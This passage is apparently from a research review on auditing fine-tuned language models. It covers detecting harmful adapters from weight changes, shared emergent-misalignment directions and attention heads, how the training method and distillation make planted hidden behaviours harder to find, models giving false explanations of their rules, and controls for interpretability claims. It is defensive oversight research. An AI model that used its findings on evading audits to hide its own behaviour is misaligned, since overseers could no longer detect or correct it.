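Paul described each ΔW with three groups of features. Magnitude features include the overall size of ΔW and its largest singular value. Shape features, such as the stable rank, measure how evenly the singular values are spread. Direction features are the cosine similarities between ΔW's strongest output directions and those of the average healthy adapter. A simple logistic regression classifier then used these features to tell the categories apart. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random adapter from one category above a random adapter from the other. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the classifier ranks every pair in the wrong order.

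The classifier scored 1.00 on every pair of categories, including the two kinds of DPO adapter. The direction features mattered most, with average weights about 10 times those of the shape features and 30 times those of the magnitude features. In the pilot, the adapter trained for 600 steps had an overall size, stable rank and effective rank within 4% of the average for the healthy adapters, even though its behaviour differed most from theirs.

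The perfect scores are weak evidence because the test sets were tiny. The distinction between inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness was tested on only five adapters, three of one kind and two of the other, so a random ranking would get a perfect score one time in ten. Paul also reports that the query matrices are useful for detecting that something changed, and the value matrices for identifying what changed. This conclusion has almost no support, because on those five adapters the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 1 for the query matrices alone and from 0.25 to 1 for the value matrices.

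The design also makes it hard to separate harmfulness from training method. The healthy adapters were trained by imitation and the harmful ones by DPO, and no adapters were trained by DPO on ordinary preferences. A classifier that detected only the training method would therefore have separated healthy from harmful perfectly. Results on the steering-derived adapters suggest that something like this happened. A classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters scored 0.00 on the steering-derived ones because it rated every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter. Within each DPO category, the adapters also seem to share the same 200 training examples and random seed and to differ mainly in training length, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those examples. Altaf's experiment with half-swapped preferences is another reason for caution, because the strongest directions looked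 much the same with or without a real preference to learn.

Paul gave the models 330 harmful requests and used a safety classifier to judge whether they complied. The drift score (the probability that an adapter is not healthy, estimated from its weights) had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the compliance rate across 24 adapters. But the healthy adapters all had drift scores near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. The inverted-helpfulness adapters also had drift scores near 0.999, but they complied with only slightly more harmful requests than the healthy ones. Paul points out that a test of harmful compliance wouldn't detect a loss of helpfulness.

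Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the overall size of ΔW had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Training length had a similar correlation with compliance, at 0.986, and longer training produces larger changes. So size may be a useful measure of severity once an auditor knows what an adapter was trained to do, but the auditor can't learn what it was trained to do from size.

The steering-derived adapters produced only repeated tokens. The safety classifier labelled much of this output unsafe, but GPT-4o judged none of 300 replies harmful. Including six of these adapters would have raised the main correlation to 0.84, and Paul was right to leave them out.

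These results come from one small base model and adapters that Paul made harmful on purpose. They also don't show that harmful behaviour has its own region in the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, a broader study of fine-tuning, looked for such a region and found none that was linearly distinct.

### Testing one model's direction in another

The experiments on shared subspaces and adapter categories don't show that any two models misbehave for the same reason. Soligo and colleagues tested for a shared cause in 2025, using models with emergent misalignment. They took a direction from the activations of one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and removed it from the activations of others.

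*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises their figures. Directions extracted from models with different training data had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two other models, which had different training data and adapter set-ups, reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

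Removing one model's direction from another gives stronger evidence of a common mechanism than cosine similarity does. A cosine of 0.8 shows that two vectors point in similar directions, but both might represent something that only accompanies misbehaviour, such as a blunt tone. Removing such a by-product wouldn't make a model behave better, so if removing model A's direction improves model B's behaviour, B's misbehaviour depended on something along that direction. The test needs to show that removing a random direction has little effect and that model B still writes coherently, because a broken model also gives fewer harmful answers.

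Interventions can also reveal a connection that an auditor would dismiss because of a low similarity score. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy at many points during the training of OLMo 3 7B. The earliest usable directions, from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model towards the same traits. This small overlap may be enough if the steering is strong.

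The convergence that Soligo and colleagues found has limits. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from models whose training data differed in format as well as subject. The table gives average cosines across layers for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Model | Training data of the two versions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
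| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The intervention also failed to carry over from one model to another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. Evidently, two models can both count as misaligned without sharing a direction that an auditor could remove to reduce misalignment in either one.

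Models with the same overall rate of misalignment may still misbehave on different prompts. Before any harmful training, Li and colleagues used the base model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to that data. After grouping prompts at similar distances, they found an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

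### From shared directions to shared parts

Many parts of a model may contribute to a direction in the residual stream, so two models could share a direction but produce it differently. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied individual attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice respectively. They copied the output of one head at a time from a misaligned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. If each model's top five were chosen at random, the expected number in common would be about 0.001.

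They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs while the model answered questions. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

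The answers remained coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads between the misaligned models and measured how much each model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one:

recovery = (preference with donor's heads − preference with base model's heads) / (preference with own heads − preference with base model's heads)

A recovery of 1 means that the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own. The financial model's average preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the base model's and −0.037 with the medical model's, so the medical model's heads restored a little over half of the effect. Across the six pairings, average recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19.

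This is good evidence that the three models use some of the same parts in similar ways. But it covers only nine test prompts, and the medical model wrote all the answers used to measure preference. A head's output also depends on the output of earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the weights of these heads.

All three models started from the same base, as did the models in the transfer tests of Soligo and colleagues, so the shared mechanism may have come from the base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found a sparse-autoencoder latent that steers the original model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, this latent activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. The evidence for transfer beyond a single chat model is weaker. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment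 persona* describes adding a misalignment direction to a model that shared only pretraining with the direction's source model. This produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

Nadaf's own experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct suggest that the mechanism predates the fine-tuning and is hard to find in the weights. Nadaf had the original model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations between the two conditions defined a subspace with a few dimensions. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing it from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Without the reckless-or-careful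 subspace, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, so the removal may have left it unable to represent a bad adviser.

But blocking the same subspace in the weight updates had no effect: 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. In the finished misaligned models, only 0.3% of the weight change lay in this subspace, and subtracting that part didn't selectively reduce the misalignment. An auditor who searched the weight difference for the direction that controls the behaviour would have found almost nothing.

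## Do these methods work on models that were not built to be studied?

In nearly every test so far, researchers deliberately gave a model one narrow behaviour and then checked whether a method could find it. Minder and colleagues warn in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this makes the traces of fine-tuning artificially strong. The way researchers plant a behaviour can also determine which methods work. For example, rank truncation exposed the AuditBench models trained on documents but not those trained on transcripts. A high score may therefore depend more on how the researchers made the test model than on how good the method is.

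### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviours in models in several different ways and compared how easy the resulting models were to interpret. They chose three harmless behaviours: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes in discussions of food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of military topics.

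Six of the seven training methods add the behaviour after the model's ordinary training. They use transcripts, invented documents or preference pairs (with DPO), alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, blends the behaviour into ordinary post-training. OLMo2-1B's developers published its training data, so the team could repeat its original DPO stage after changing or adding less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs. The team also trained versions of gemma-3-1b-it by applying OLMo's DPO stage after Google's own training. Together with some repeat runs, this produced 61 models.

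A model that shows its trained behaviour more often might be easier to interpret for that reason alone, so the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the model versions trained for each behaviour showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. For OLMo, the rates were 23% to 31% for the cake facts, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. Without the extra training, OLMo mentioned submarines 21% of the time and showed each of the other two behaviours about 3% of the time. On unrelated prompts, none of the models in the main comparison showed its behaviour more than 1% of the time.

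They then tried four reading methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. All four used the difference between a model's activations and those of its ancestor, the checkpoint from before the DPO stage.

The logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models show how much the training method matters. A judge picked out the submarine-related words from the lens's top 100 tokens. The last column gives their combined probability in the final layer, averaged over token positions.

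| Training | Mentions submarines when relevant | Probability on related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Preference pairs | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Preference pairs, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Integrated | 80.5% | 3.4% |

The integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often than the others, yet its score is a twentieth of the highest one. (The table leaves out the two models trained on documents, because an investigator could often guess their behaviour from their ordinary replies to unrelated prompts.)

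The ranking doesn't carry over to other behaviours. For the cake facts, the document-trained models scored highest on the same measure, at just over 2%, while the transcript-trained models scored close to zero. Switching from OLMo to Gemma also reordered the methods in some cases. When the team replaced the submarine data with examples that a language model had written from scratch, the new models were harder to interpret, even though they mentioned submarines about as often.

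Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect here, although Minder and colleagues had found that it weakened the trace. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

The results were fairly stable when the team repeated the same training method, although the title suggests that they are a matter of luck. Shuffling the training data for the cake models changed the scores much less than changing the training method did. But the team checked this only for the cake behaviour, which was already hard to read, so the scores had little room to vary.

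### Integrated training and distillation

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for all three behaviours and both base models. The integrated version of the Italian-food models scored highest with the logit lens, but this apparent exception comes from layer 7, where the team reports that no Italian-food model scored above the noise.

Distillation made models even harder to interpret. The team took "teachers" from each of the training methods used for the 61 models, had them answer prompts from the relevant domain, and trained a fresh "student" on the answers. To rule out subliminal learning, the team always paired Gemma teachers with OLMo students and OLMo teachers with Gemma students. They made 96 students and tuned them to show the behaviour about as often as their teachers. The table gives the average share of cases in which an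 investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour.

| Models | Accuracy with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given preference pairs after ordinary training | 6.0% |
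| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the methods partly detect the unnatural style of the original training data. A student is trained only on its teacher's normal writing, so it doesn't pick up that style. This is plausible but can't fully explain the results, because some students were easy to read. Their teachers were ordinary models with an instruction in the prompt, and these teachers showed the behaviour on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts. This leakage may partly explain why their students were easier to read.

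The distillation result is probably the most worrying for auditors. Developers routinely train models on other models' outputs, as DeepSeek did with its R1 transcripts, so a model could realistically acquire a behaviour this way.

The team recommends that benchmark developers plant each behaviour by several methods and in more than one base model, include distilled models, match how often the models show the behaviour, and report those rates. They also advise against treating a result on any single model as meaningful. Integrated training only partly solves the problem. According to the online summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, its authors still expect fully realistic training to give significantly different results.

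The study is limited to three harmless behaviours and to models with about a billion parameters, which is probably too few for behaviours such as strategic deception. The team changed only the DPO stage. They expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to detect, but didn't test this. Activation oracles were the only method they ran on every student. Two models can also mention submarines equally often but differ in other ways that make one easier to interpret.

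Larger models may not be easier to study. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, agents, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. The strongest results in the Lottery also generally needed a reference model, and many frontier models have no obvious one.

### Damaged test models

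Narrow training can also make a method look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two of the Lottery's cake models that showed the behaviour equally often. The logit lens found fewer cake-related words in the one that repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 of the OLMo models, the logit lens tended to work better on models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (rank correlation 0.76). The models also differ in how they were trained, so this doesn't show that damage from narrow training is what hides the behaviour.

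Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over imitating example answers. They also suggest moving the trained weights part of the way back to the base model's:

W = (1 − q) · W(base) + q · W(trained)

One model was trained to favour aggressive treatment for young patients. Keeping 80% of the change from that training (q = 0.8) left the rate of biased answers about the same, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's reasoning moved back towards the base model's. At 60% or less, the bias became too weak for the experiment.

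Wang and colleagues' advice on data conflicts with that of Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, adding ordinary conversations made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's, partly because the model copied the formatting of the added data. Their models had almost no readable trace in the activations before mixing, so there was nothing for it to fix. A benchmark developer should probably measure both the trace in the activations and the change in written reasoning before deciding whether to mix in unrelated data.

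### Does looking inside beat looking at outputs?

An auditor doesn't need a model's weights if they can learn the same things by talking to it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had learned a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each input had ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and the rule depended on one to four of them. An investigator saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict others.

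Some of the models had also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some had learned to give a false explanation that named irrelevant fields, and some had not been trained to explain their rule. The table shows how many of the models' other decisions the investigator predicted correctly.

| Information given to the investigator | No explanation training | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
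| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Decisions and sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. Of the internal methods, only this one and a simpler gradient method reliably helped, by about 3 to 6 percentage points. When the model's explanation was truthful, reading it worked at least as well.

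Zhong and colleagues also examined what the scores measure. For the logit lens, the field being scored explained 47% of the variation in the scores, and whether the rule used that field explained only about 2% more. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens evidently showed that the model represented a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected its decision.

None of these methods used the base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether model diffing works. Agents given the Activation Difference Lens did outperform agents that could only chat with the model, but those tests used narrowly trained models, and narrow training leaves a strong trace in the activations.

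Wang and colleagues got mixed results from auditing 163 models with a planted bias in their medical answers. The auditor could always question the model and read its reasoning. Adding any of three internal tools helped with racial bias. But with age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the auditor's average grade by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The auditor did best without internal tools on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

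### Two ways to compare outputs

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to analyse models when an auditor has only their outputs. Both start with two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and produce statements such as "model A gives shorter answers".

In the simpler approach, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group in a sentence. The other approach feeds the prompts and replies to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has a sparse autoencoder attached. This approach finds latents that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's, and a language model turns them into statements. Both approaches use the two models' replies and not their activations, so comparing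 the approaches does not compare internal methods with external ones.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2025 paper that introduced the second approach, had reported that it found bigger differences at a lower cost than two language-model baselines. Kempf and colleagues improved the baseline, adjusted the sparse-autoencoder method, and judged the statements on five criteria. Two of them use a language-model judge and 500 new prompts:

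frequency = pairs of replies where the difference appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it points to the right model / pairs where it appears

The earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A difference that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous behaviour would care about the first and could ignore the second, so reporting frequency and accuracy separately makes sense.

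The other criteria are how interesting and how abstract a statement is, and how many of a method's statements hold up on the data that produced them. Three language models rated the statements for interest and abstraction.

Overall, the approaches did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model approach gave more abstract statements in every comparison, and usually more of its statements held up. The sparse autoencoder was better at details of wording and notation. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its statements were also more accurate on average (72% versus 63%).

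The Gemini comparison is the most relevant here because nobody had planted a behaviour in either version. Both approaches found that the newer version used more tables. The language model described tables as a way to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder's statement was about the characters that mark out a table. A direct count confirmed this increase, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's replies and 0.7% of the older one's. Mathematical notation had also increased, but only the sparse-autoencoder approach explicitly reported it.

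On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both approaches detected the harmful advice. Only the language-model approach also detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both approaches failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption does show up when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but few of the 1,000 prompts could have elicited it. Even on the 57 most suitable prompts, it appeared in less than 7% of the trained model's replies, which was not significantly different from the original model's rate. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, though they didn't test this. Their criteria apply only to the statements a method produces, so they can't measure what the method missed.

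### What a claimed finding should pass

These checks address the most common ways a report can be wrong when a researcher claims that a direction, latent or label explains what fine-tuning did.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Wrong-model control: repeat the analysis on a model without the behaviour | If the answer stays the same, it didn't come from this model. |
| Random-direction control: intervene with random directions of the same size | Almost any large disturbance changes what a model writes. |
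| Benign-training control: train another model the same way on harmless data | Fine-tuning leaves marks whatever it teaches, as the rotating write vectors of rank-1 adapters did. |
| Causal test: add or remove the proposed concept and watch the behaviour | Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. |
| Blinded judge: have someone who doesn't know the answer interpret the evidence | A person who knows the answer can find hints of it in almost any word list. |
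| Plain prompting: give an investigator the same number of prompts and no internal tools | If asking works as well, the internal method added nothing. |

The Lottery experiments show how a result can fail one of these checks. Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on the Gemma models. On prompts about food or military matters, without subtracting the base model, many latents looked relevant to the planted behaviour. But many also looked relevant in the original Gemma, which had no planted behaviour, so they were probably responding to the subject of the prompts. On unrelated prompts, with the base model subtracted, only one of twelve models scored above the noise. The team left sparse autoencoders out of its main results.

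In the wrong-model control for activation oracles, the judge for each behaviour graded guesses about models trained on a different behaviour. The judge for submarines accepted up to about 6% of the guesses about the Italian-food models, almost entirely because of one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

The logit lens and Jacobian lens scores, by contrast, came from a judge who already knew the behaviour. The 68.7% score for the transcript-trained submarine model therefore shows that the output contained evidence of the behaviour, but not that an auditor who didn't know about the submarines would have understood it.
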